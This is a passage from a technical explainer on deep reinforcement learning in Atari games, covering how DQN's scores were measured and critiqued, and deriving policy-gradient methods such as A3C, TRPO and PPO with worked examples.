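| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the linear learners in every game and the human player in three. Mnih and colleagues called its Beam Rider result close to human performance, though it scored little more than half as much as the human. In Q*bert and Seaquest, it scored about a tenth as much as the human or less. The researchers explained that these games, like Space Invaders, need strategies that extend over long time scales. Discounting makes such strategies hard to learn. With the 2015 agent's discount factor of 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, a reward one minute away has about a ten-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one.

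"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" also compared DQN with HyperNEAT, a method that evolves networks instead of training them. The emulator contains no randomness, so HyperNEAT could find a successful sequence of moves and repeat it. The paper therefore judged HyperNEAT only by its best single game. DQN's average score was higher than HyperNEAT's best score in every game except Space Invaders, where even DQN's best game scored only 1,075, compared with 1,720 for HyperNEAT.

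### Forty-nine games and a percentage

Scores in different games have different units, so the 2015 paper put them on a common scale:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN beat random play by 399.5 points and the tester beat random play by 30.1, which gives DQN a normalised score of 1,327%. Mnih and colleagues reported that DQN did better than the best earlier learning methods in 43 of the 49 games and scored above 75%, their threshold for play broadly comparable to the tester's, in 29.

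The appendix of the Double DQN paper by van Hasselt and colleagues lists the scores for all 49 games, including these:

| Game | Random play | Tester | DQN (2015) | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 78% |
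| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 75% to 100%, the tester's own score, would reduce the count of human-level games from 29 to 23, slightly under half. The choice of average makes an even bigger difference. The median game is at 93.5%, but the mean is 241% because a few enormous percentages pull it up. Some of those percentages are due as much to the tester's low score as to the agent's high one. In Video Pinball, the tester beat random play by only about 1,000 points, or 6%, so almost any competent play produces a huge percentage.

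DQN's best games ranged in appearance from boxing to side-scrolling shooters, but many reward quick and accurate reactions. Breakout also required something like a plan, and the agent learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through it to the other side. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, described this tunnel as a far-sighted strategy that achieved the maximum attainable score. DQN's average score of 401 was below the maximum, since clearing just the first wall is worth 448 points.

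### One tester, two hours, five minutes

The human tester used the same emulator as the agents, at normal speed, and could not pause, save or reload. Mnih and colleagues turned the sound off so that the tester and the agents had the same input. The tester's score in each game is an average over about 20 attempts of at most five minutes. DQN's score is an average over 30 attempts with the same time limit. In these attempts, DQN took a random action 5% of the time.

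DQN and the human tester each had advantages. DQN had about 38 days of play in each game, more than 400 times the tester's practice. It could also change its action 15 times a second, while a person can press the fire button about ten times a second at most, according to Mnih and colleagues. But the tester already knew what a ball, a ladder and a key are.

One person's score after two hours of practice is also an unreliable standard. The human scores in the 2013 and 2015 papers differ considerably, although both followed about two hours of play. In Pong, the 2013 player lost by three points on average, while the 2015 tester won by nine. In Space Invaders, the human score was 3,690 in the 2013 paper and 1,652 in the 2015 paper. DQN's 2015 score in that game is 121% on the published scale, but would be about 52% using the 2013 human score. Some of the difference between the human scores may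 arise because one paper reported the median of the attempts and the other the mean.

The five-minute limit mostly lowered the human's scores. In Seaquest, a good player can survive much longer and keep scoring. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported results from a harder test, devised by Arun Nair and colleagues at DeepMind, in which play lasted up to 30 minutes and began from 100 positions taken from a human expert's games. The human score in Seaquest doubled to 40,426, while DQN's fell to 2,794. Across the 49 games, DQN's median dropped from 93.5% to 47.5%. Because the test changed both the time limit and the starting positions, the results do not separate their effects. The scale does not work for Video Pinball, where random play outscored the human by 20,452 to 15,641, making the denominator negative.

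DQN's successors recovered most of this loss within a year. On the same harder test, Double DQN had a median of 88.4%, and a tuned version reached 116.7%.

### Against the world records

By 2019, reports of "superhuman" Atari agents were common. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaced the tester's scores with human world records, which were found for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200%. With the world record set as 100%, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

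If the median record is 44 times the tester's margin over random play, the tester's own median on the record scale is only about 2.3%. Rainbow was better than a professional with two hours' practice and far worse than the best specialist in each game. Mnih and colleagues had compared DQN only with a professional tester, so the world records do not refute their claim. The records do count against later uses of "superhuman" that did not specify the human baseline.

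Time limits distort this comparison too. Players set many of the records over several hours, but most recent papers stopped each game after 30 minutes. In Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never loses, so its score mainly reflects how long the game lasts. Several agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis because they had all reached the maximum possible in 30 minutes. One published Atlantis score was so high that Toromanoff and colleagues thought it impossible within that limit.

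They recommended removing the time limit and stopping a game only after five minutes without reward. The second rule was necessary because a bug sometimes froze Battle Zone, and an agent could then press buttons for 20 hours without scoring or losing. With no time limit and stricter training rules, Rainbow's median was 2.8% of the record. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, published in 2021, also scored agents, including the later ones discussed below, against world records.

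### Lucky runs and memorised games

Other criticisms concern how the agents got their scores. For the 2015 results, Mnih and colleagues trained DQN once on each game. They tested it every four million emulator frames, or about 50 times per run, then evaluated the best version again and reported that score. Reporting only the best version hides any later collapse in performance, and a single run cannot show how much the results vary by chance.

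Machado and colleagues trained DQN five times on each of 60 games and reported its average score over the last 100 episodes of training. They did not tell the agent when it lost a life, and they made all 18 joystick actions available in every game. After the same amount of play as in 2015, DQN averaged 1,486 in Seaquest (5,286 in 2015), 2,867 in Asterix (6,012) and 824 in Space Invaders (1,976). The gap shows how much a headline score depends on what is reported. It is not an error in the original paper, because the two sets of numbers measure different things. The second half of training brought a statistically significant improvement in only 18 of the 60 games, though five runs are too few to detect small gains.

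The emulator's lack of randomness raised a more basic doubt about high scores, since an agent could earn them by memorising action sequences. Some of the same researchers had written a program called the Brute to show how well memory alone could do. It keeps a tree of every action sequence it has tried and the score each one earned, then repeats the best sequence with occasional random changes. It doesn't generalise from one screen to another. Even so, it had outscored the best learning method of its time in 45 of 55 games.

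Machado and colleagues therefore introduced *sticky actions*. At every frame there is a 25% chance that the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A memorised sequence soon goes out of step with the game, while an agent that responds to the screen can adjust. After 50 million frames of training, the scores were:

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
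|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

This is the best evidence in DQN's favour from any of the re-examinations, because it shows that DQN had not just learned a list of moves. The Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's score hardly changed. Across all 60 games, Machado and colleagues found that DQN did worse than in earlier published results only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

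### Simple features that nearly caught up

The linear learners of 2012 had trained on far less play than DQN, and their features were crude, so DQN's advantage over them was weaker evidence than it seemed that a network must learn its own features. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2016) kept the linear method and improved the features in three steps, each copying something that DQN's design already provided.

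The first change was to encode relative position. A new feature might record that yellow appears three tiles below red anywhere on the screen, whereas the earlier features tied each colour to one tile. A convolutional network gains something similar by using the same filter everywhere. The change improved the average Pong result after 5,000 games of training from a 19-point loss to a win by about five points.

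They then added features for movement by comparing the colours on the current screen with those five frames earlier. DQN gets similar information by receiving four images at once. They also grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into "blobs", so that a feature would describe an object more often than a stray pixel. The final set has about 115 million possible features, but few are active at any time. A Pong screen, for example, can contain as few as six blobs.

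Liang and colleagues trained this learner 24 times on each game for 200 million frames, as much play as DQN had. A randomly chosen run in a randomly chosen game had a 41% chance of beating DQN's published score. The learner's median run beat DQN in 21 of the 49 games. It passed 75% of the tester's score in 20 games, while DQN did so in 29. On an ordinary processor the linear learner made between 56 and 300 decisions a second, against about five for DQN, although DQN runs much faster on a graphics processor.

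Liang and colleagues concluded that their linear learner was competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall. Much of DQN's advantage over the older learners therefore came from general properties of its input and convolutional layers, such as treating a pattern the same wherever it appears on the screen, and less from features specific to each game. DQN still deserves considerable credit. Liang and colleagues knew what to build because DQN had worked, and their features relied on blobs of uniform colour, which suit 1970s graphics but not photographs. A convolutional network can be retrained for other kinds of image without anyone redesigning the features.

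The learned features also did some things that pairs of blobs could not. In Breakout, where the state of the whole wall matters, DQN scored 401 and the linear learner 47. When Mnih and colleagues examined the last hidden layer of the Space Invaders network, they found that it represented some different-looking screens similarly. These screens differed mainly in the orange bunkers that shelter the player, which hardly matter near the end of a level. The agent also predicted high values for screens either full of enemies or nearly empty, since clearing the last few brings a new wave to shoot. In Frostbite, however, the linear learner scored 3,390 and DQN 328.

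### Rewards that random play rarely finds

DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in an underground maze full of traps. To earn the first points, the player must cross a room using ladders and a rope, jump over a rolling skull, and reach a key, and one mistimed jump is usually fatal.

Until the agent finds a reward, every target in its training is zero apart from the network's own errors. All actions then have nearly the same value, so exploration is little better than random. A random player that needed ten particular choices in a row from 18 actions would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Real games are easier than this because many joystick sequences lead to the same place, but thousands of actions may separate the start from the first reward. The problem also shows up in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), where Double DQN's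 value estimates were too high in every game measured except Montezuma's Revenge.

Exploration is only part of the difficulty. Machado and colleagues found that DQN occasionally reached a reward in Montezuma's Revenge but never learned to do so reliably. Uniform replay makes this worse because it samples a rare success no more often than any of the million ordinary steps stored with it. In Pitfall!, as in Tennis, an agent may learn to do nothing.

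Researchers have since solved Montezuma's Revenge in more than one way. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, returns there by restoring a saved state of the emulator, and explores at random from that point, whereas an ordinary agent has to survive the whole journey again each time. Once Go-Explore has found a good route, a second stage trains a network to follow it even when the game includes some randomness. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points without any game-specific knowledge, about ten times the tester's score. Toromanoff and colleagues objected to removing randomness during training, because most real tasks don't allow it. A later version of Go-Explore replaced the saved states with a policy trained to travel back to a chosen place.

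*Agent57* (2020) describes a DeepMind agent that uses no saved states. It gives itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it trains a family of policies that give different weights to novelty and to later rewards. A separate program learns which policies to use at each stage of training. Agent57 was the first agent to exceed the tester's score in all 57 games of the expanded standard set. Skiing, where it averaged −4,203, was among the hardest because the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the run, which makes it difficult to work out which turns caused it.

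Another route is to show the agent how people play. Human demonstrations help in these games, and researchers later combined them with human preferences.

### Thirty-eight days per game

DQN trained on 38 days of play in each game, or 200 million emulator frames. It needed so much play partly because it started from random weights and had to learn which patterns of pixels matter from the score alone, which rarely changes. Q-learning also passes each reward back only one step at a time. Machado and colleagues found that after 10 million frames, or about two days of play, DQN outscored the linear learner with ready-made features in less than a fifth of the games.

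The agents that solved the hard games needed far more play. Agent57's final scores come from about 90 billion frames per game, or roughly 47 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents MEME, a DeepMind agent that builds on Agent57 and learns much more from each frame. The table compares some of MEME's scores with those of DQN and the human tester. Test conditions differ between the papers, so only large gaps are informative.

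| Game | Tester | DQN, 200 million frames | Agent57, 1 billion | Agent57, 90 billion | MEME, 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 6,875 | 3,069 | 3,094 | 252,890 | 41,049 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 6,012 | 2,778 | 763,477 | 861,781 |
| Asteroids | 13,157 | 1,629 | 2,423 | 105,058 | 217,587 |
| Beam Rider | 5,775 | 6,846 | 2,057 | 283,845 | 68,535 |

After a billion frames, Agent57 still scored below the human tester in all four games. MEME outscored the tester in all four after 200 million frames, and in Asterix and Asteroids it also outscored Agent57's final version.

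Other researchers tried to match the tester with the same two hours of play. In the Atari 100k benchmark, the agent makes 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, which takes 400,000 frames, or one five-hundredth of DQN's training. In 2021 EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, passed the tester's level on average. Two years later BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), built by Max Schwarzer and colleagues, scored just above the tester's level of 100%, averaged over the middle half of the results. BBF descends directly from DQN and Rainbow and doesn't plan. It has a much larger network, performs many more updates for each step of play, and periodically resets part of its weights so that the network doesn't get stuck on its earliest experience.

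The original gap in data has closed on these 26 games, but they leave out Montezuma's Revenge and others where exploration is hardest. Researchers had also spent a decade adjusting such agents on the same few dozen games, so the result depended on more experience than the two hours. Machado and colleagues had warned of this in 2017 and wanted researchers to choose settings on one group of games and report scores on another.

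### A separate network for every game

DQN used a separate network for each of the 49 games. What it learned in Space Invaders did not help it play Demon Attack, although in both games the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at enemies above. Each new game required another 38 days of play. Toromanoff and colleagues estimated that training on all 61 of their games would take more than a year on one graphics processor.

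One network can in principle learn many games through Q-learning, but two things make this difficult. The games share the same weights, so an update that improves play in one can worsen it in another. The games also give rewards at very different rates. Even with every reward clipped to 1 or −1, a game with frequent rewards produces larger values and larger errors than one with rare rewards, so it dominates the training.

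In 2018 a DeepMind team led by Matteo Hessel addressed the second problem with PopArt, which rescales the values for each game so that all games have a similar influence. A single network then exceeded the tester in the median game across all 57. In 2022 Kuang-Huei Lee and colleagues at Google trained a single transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on recordings of other agents' play. It played up to 46 games at close to human level. The approach therefore did not require a separate network for each game, as the 2015 work had used, but one network per game remains a common way to test new algorithms. *Deep Double Q-learning* reports that its method beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 games, and it still measures performance against the old tester.

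### Small changes to the game

People who can play Breakout can still play if the paddle is placed slightly higher on the screen, but an agent trained from pixels often can't. The agent learns to estimate values correctly for the screens it sees in training, and many different functions of the pixels would produce those values. Nothing in this training favors a function that uses the distance between the ball and the paddle over one that uses their exact positions.

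The test with human starting positions indicates the size of the problem, because it didn't change the rules or the graphics. In Asterix, DQN's score fell from 6,012 to 125, below the 165 that random play earned from the same positions. In Wizard of Wor, it fell from 3,393 to 246, also below random play. These agents were relying on situations that usually follow the normal opening. This is consistent with the sticky-actions result, because an agent can cope with a delayed button press and still fail in a part of the game it has rarely visited. Double DQN did better in Asterix, with 5,285 points, but not in Wizard of Wor.

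In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained A3C, a successor of DQN, on Breakout and then moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks. The trained agent could no longer play properly. Machado and colleagues made such tests easier to run by adding the consoles' original difficulty switches and game variants to the Arcade Learning Environment. Training on many versions of a game helps, because the network has to rely on what they share, but it has not solved the problem. In 2025 Quentin Delfosse and colleagues simplified Atari games, for example by removing obstacles or stopping enemies from moving. Trained agents' scores often fell sharply, while people had no trouble.

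General-purpose models have learned about keys, ladders and enemies from text before they play a game, and they use the same weights for every game. When Nicholas Waytowich and colleagues gave several such models Atari screens in 2024 and asked for joystick actions, the models scored far below both people and trained agents. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how their successors would perform. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game that takes a person dozens of hours, without any trial-and-error training on that game. Software helped it by reading information from the game's memory and providing tools for finding routes. Pokémon also waits for the player's next move, whereas DQN had to choose an action 15 times a second.

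## Adjusting the policy directly: the policy-gradient methods

DQN chooses actions using its estimates of their values and has no separate policy. A policy-gradient method trains a network to output a probability for each action, adjusting the weights so that actions with good results become more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which replaced the Atari score with human judgements, used two policy-gradient methods, A2C and TRPO. Both were developed in the same few years as DQN's successors.

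### Deriving the gradient

Take a game with a single decision. The policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$, where θ stands for the network's weights, and the action earns a return $R(a)$. The expected return is the average of $R(a)$ weighted by these probabilities. Its gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which to change the weights so that the expected return rises fastest:

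$$\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a) = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

The last step uses the fact that the derivative of $\log \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. This turns the sum into an average over actions sampled from the policy, which an agent can estimate by playing.

In a longer game, the probability of a whole sequence of screens and actions is a product of the policy's probabilities and the game's own. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The game's terms then drop out, because they don't depend on θ, so the agent needs no knowledge of the game's rules. An action also can't affect rewards that came before it, which leaves

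$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return of the game and $R_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. Ronald Williams published this learning rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

### An example with two actions

Suppose the only actions are "up", which gives a return of 11, and "down", which gives a return of 9. A single weight θ sets the probability of "up" to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At θ = 0 the two actions are equally likely, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is +0.5 for "up" and −0.5 for "down".

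The agent's estimate of the gradient is 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 if it picks "up" and −0.5 × 9 = −4.5 if it picks "down". The average of the two is 0.5, which is the correct gradient and would make "up" slightly more likely. But each estimate is off by 5, ten times the true gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, one try at "up" raises its probability from 50% to 63%, and one try at "down" lowers it to 39%. Because both returns are positive, the rule reinforces whatever the agent does, and the policy comes to favor the better action only over many tries.

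Subtracting the average return, 10, before multiplying removes the noise in this example without changing the average update. Picking "up" now gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and picking "down" gives −0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so the probability of "up" rises to 51.2% either way.

The number subtracted is called a *baseline*. It may depend on the state but not on the action, and any such baseline $b(s)$ leaves the average unchanged:

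$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so they can't all rise at once, and a bonus shared by every action has no effect on average. In a real game, some noise remains even with a good baseline, because the return also depends on everything that happens after the action.

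The usual baseline is the *state value* $V(s)$, the return that the current policy can expect from state $s$. What is left after subtracting it estimates the *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the return expected after taking action $a$ and then following the current policy, rather than the best possible policy. A positive advantage means the action did better than the current policy does on average in that situation.

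Since nobody knows $V$ in advance, a second network learns to estimate it, or the policy network gets an extra output for it. The policy is then the *actor* and the value estimate the *critic*, and the whole is an *actor-critic* method. The critic also saves the agent from having to wait for the end of the game. After a few steps the program can add up the rewards so far and let the critic estimate the rest. Suppose the critic puts the present state at 2.5, the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the critic puts the state after them at 2. With γ = 0.99 the advantage of the action taken now is

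$$0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.99^3 \times 2 - 2.5 \approx 0.42$$

and the program makes that action more likely.

Policy-gradient methods had even weaker theoretical guarantees than Q-learning with a table. The expected return can have many local maxima as a function of the weights, so following its gradient could in principle lead to one that is not the best. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) note in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that policy gradients became standard in more and more fields while little was known about whether they converge to the best policy. Researchers have only recently proved that they do in well-structured settings.

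### A3C: many actors instead of a memory

The policy gradient is an average over actions chosen by the current policy. An older policy chose its actions with different probabilities, so a plain policy-gradient method cannot learn from old steps stored in a replay memory, as DQN does. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) instead got varied data by running many copies of a game at once.

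Their best method was asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. Sixteen copies of the agent run on the 16 cores of one ordinary processor, each in its own copy of the game. Each agent plays for a few steps, computes advantages as in the example above, and applies the resulting gradient to a set of weights that all the agents share. The method is called "asynchronous" because the agents don't wait for each other before updating the weights. The actor and the critic share one convolutional network up to its last layer. To keep the agent from settling on one action too early, the objective also includes a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities.

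The table gives scores as percentages of the human tester's, over 57 Atari games and from starting positions taken from human play.

| Method | Training time | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 days, graphics processor | 122% | 47.5% |
| Double DQN | 8 days, graphics processor | 333% | 110.9% |
| DQN with prioritised replay | 8 days, graphics processor | 464% | 127.6% |
| A3C | 1 day, 16 processor cores | 344% | 68.2% |
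| A3C | 4 days, 16 processor cores | 497% | 116.6% |
| A3C with a recurrent layer | 4 days, 16 processor cores | 623% | 112.6% |

(A recurrent layer carries information forward from earlier screens.) Mnih and colleagues wrote that A3C surpassed the state of the art in half the training time. That is true of the mean score, but prioritised replay still had the higher median. They tested the agent's final weights, a stricter rule than the one used for the 2015 DQN results. Their separate comparison of learning speed on five games was less even-handed, since it averaged the best five of 50 runs for the asynchronous methods but five ordinary runs for DQN.

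A3C reduced training time and hardware requirements, but it discards each stretch of play after one update. Mnih and colleagues expected that adding a replay memory could make much better use of the data. They showed that parallel play can stabilise training in place of replay, for Q-learning and SARSA as well as for actor-critic, although the parallel versions of Q-learning and SARSA kept a target network and A3C had none. One-step Q-learning reached a reference score 24 times as fast with 16 parallel copies as with one. The extra computing power can't explain all of that speedup, so the variety of the data must have helped too.

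A3C also worked where DQN could not be applied directly. DQN needs one output per action, but a robot's joint accepts any force within a range. A policy network can instead output the centre of a bell curve over forces and draw the action from that curve. On a set of simulated movement tasks, A3C found good solutions within a day, and typically within a few hours.

*A2C* is the synchronous form of A3C and uses the same advantage and update. All the copies play a few steps, the program waits for the slowest, and then it makes a single update from the combined data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that A2C performed as well as A3C or better, so updating without waiting had not improved the scores. A3C came first, though the names suggest otherwise and Plaat describes it as a parallel implementation of A2C.

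### TRPO: a limit on each step

The gradient indicates which direction to change the policy in, but not how far. Too large a step is hard to correct because the agent collects its next data with the updated policy. For example, if the update makes the agent run into a wall, the next batch of data will contain only that behavior.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the distance. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one that collected the data:

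$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The program then looks for the new policy's weights θ that

$$\text{maximise } \; \mathbb{E}\left[\rho_t(\theta)\, A_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}},\, \pi_{\text{new}}\right)\right] \le \delta$$

The quantity to maximise rises when good actions become more likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are equal. In the movement experiments, δ, the limit on the average divergence, was 0.01. A policy that chooses between two actions at 50% each could then move to about 57% and 43%. Because the limit applies to the average over states, the policy can change more than this in some states if it changes less in others.

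This design is loosely based on a theorem. Schulman and colleagues proved that the policy's true performance can't fall if each update maximises the same quantity minus a penalty, which is a constant $C$ times the largest KL divergence in any state. But with γ = 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which would make the steps too small to be useful. So they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit and the largest divergence with the average one, and they also ignored errors in the estimated advantages. The guarantee no longer holds after these changes, so the support for the practical algorithm is experimental. It learned to make simulated figures swim, hop and walk, whereas an older method with a fixed penalty learned neither hopping nor walking.

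The Atari evidence for TRPO is thin. In its plain form, TRPO beat the 2013 DQN in four of seven games, each time by less than 15%, but scored 10.8 in Breakout against DQN's 168. Schulman and colleagues ran each game once and warned that results varied substantially between runs. They valued the method's ability to handle both walking robots and screen images.

### PPO: clipping the incentive

Enforcing TRPO's constraint takes second-order calculations, which track how the divergence curves as the weights change. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) drops the constraint and changes the objective so that a large move no longer pays:

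$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}\left(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\right) A_t\right)\right]$$

With ε = 0.2, the value that worked best, ratios below 0.8 count as 0.8 and ratios above 1.2 as 1.2.

Suppose an action had a probability of 50% when the agent took it, its advantage was +2, and the updates so far have raised the probability to 65%. The ratio is 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, and it stays at 2.4 however much further the probability rises. The gradient from this step is therefore zero, so the step no longer contributes to raising the action's probability.

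If the advantage is −2 and the ratio is still 1.3, a bad action has become more likely. This can happen because the policy uses the same weights in every situation, so an update for one can change its behavior in another. The unclipped term is −2.6 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum is −2.6, so clipping has no effect and the gradient lowers the action's probability. The objective takes the minimum because the clipped term alone would also be flat here, leaving no gradient to correct the mistake.

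Clipping removes the reward for moving the ratio past the limits, but it doesn't prevent the ratio from going past them. In practice, this is enough to let the program reuse its data. PPO gathers a batch from parallel copies of the agent, as A2C does, but makes several passes over the batch before discarding it. Schulman and colleagues tested these methods on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that random play was 0 and the best run was 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random play, because performance collapsed on one task.

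PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30 of 49 Atari games, compared with 18 for ACER, an actor-critic method with a replay memory, and one for A2C. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19, so PPO learned faster but ACER more often finished with a higher score. Schulman and colleagues stressed that PPO was much simpler and required changing only a few lines of a plain policy-gradient program. Developers later used PPO to train language models, and work such as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from its objective.

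### How far to trust the comparisons

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and every later random choice. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A standard significance test gave p = 0.0016, even though the difference was due only to chance. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some divisions will show larger differences than others, so the result is best taken as an illustration. It is still worrying because, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

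The code mattered as much as the luck. Three published programs that all implement TRPO, run with the same settings, gave these average scores:

| TRPO program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2015 code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

The program that ranked last on one robot ranked first on the other. PPO was just as sensitive to the size of its policy network. Increasing the network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 units lowered its HalfCheetah score from 2,201 to −1,180 and its Hopper score from 2,790 to 61. A larger network probably needs a different learning rate or clip range, but a reader who saw results for only one network size could misjudge PPO.

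Multiplying all rewards by a constant should not change which policy is best, but Henderson and colleagues found that it also changed the results of DDPG, a method that learns action values for continuous control. The direction of the change was inconsistent. This sensitivity matters for preference-based training because the scale of the learned reward is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their rewards to a constant spread.

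A useless policy can also get a high score. In a swimming task, an agent that curls up and flails earns about 130 points without swimming, and its learning curve rises like any other. Henderson and colleagues recommended showing videos of the behaviour alongside the numbers.

The gap between PPO with and without a limit on its updates is large enough to trust. The lead of clipped PPO over the version with a KL penalty, 0.82 against 0.74 from three seeds per task, is much less reliable, as is any ranking of TRPO against DQN from single runs.

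### When the reward changes during training

In the 2017 preference experiments, the reward model learned from human comparisons while the agent trained on its output, so the same screen could earn different rewards at different points in training. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they therefore preferred methods that are robust to changes in the reward, and chose policy gradients, which had already succeeded on similar problems in imitation learning. They used A2C for Atari and TRPO for simulated robots, and did not test Q-learning for comparison.

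Suppose an early reward model gives 0.5 to a screen where the paddle sits in a corner, and later comparisons lower this to −0.5. An A2C agent scores its next stretch of play with the new number and no longer uses the old one. DQN stores rewards in its replay memory, so it would keep training on 0.5 until a million further steps had replaced the old entries. Its action values are also built from past rewards, and it chooses actions using only those values. A2C's critic goes out of date as well, but an inaccurate baseline mostly adds noise, and the new rewards still move the policy in the right direction.

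Policy-gradient methods can also struggle when the reward changes during training. A policy usually concentrates on a few actions as training goes on, so the agent may no longer try others that have become worthwhile. TRPO relies on its small steps to keep the agent exploring for long enough, which is not sufficient when the reward changes. Christiano and colleagues had to adjust only one setting, the entropy bonus for TRPO.

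The objection to replay, however, applies only to rewards stored as fixed numbers. The stored screens and actions remain accurate even when the reward changes. Riedmiller had left costs out of his stored data in 2005 for this reason. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, did the same with a learned reward. Their agent was a DQN with double Q-learning, a dueling network and prioritised replay. Its memory held no rewards, and the current reward model scored each batch when it was drawn. For a batch of 32, this takes one extra pass through a small network.

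They compared their scores, without demonstrations, with those of the 2017 agent, which they call A3C:

| Game | DQN variant, 6,800 comparisons | 2017 agent, 5,500 | DQN variant, 3,400 | 2017 agent, 3,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,000 |
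| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |

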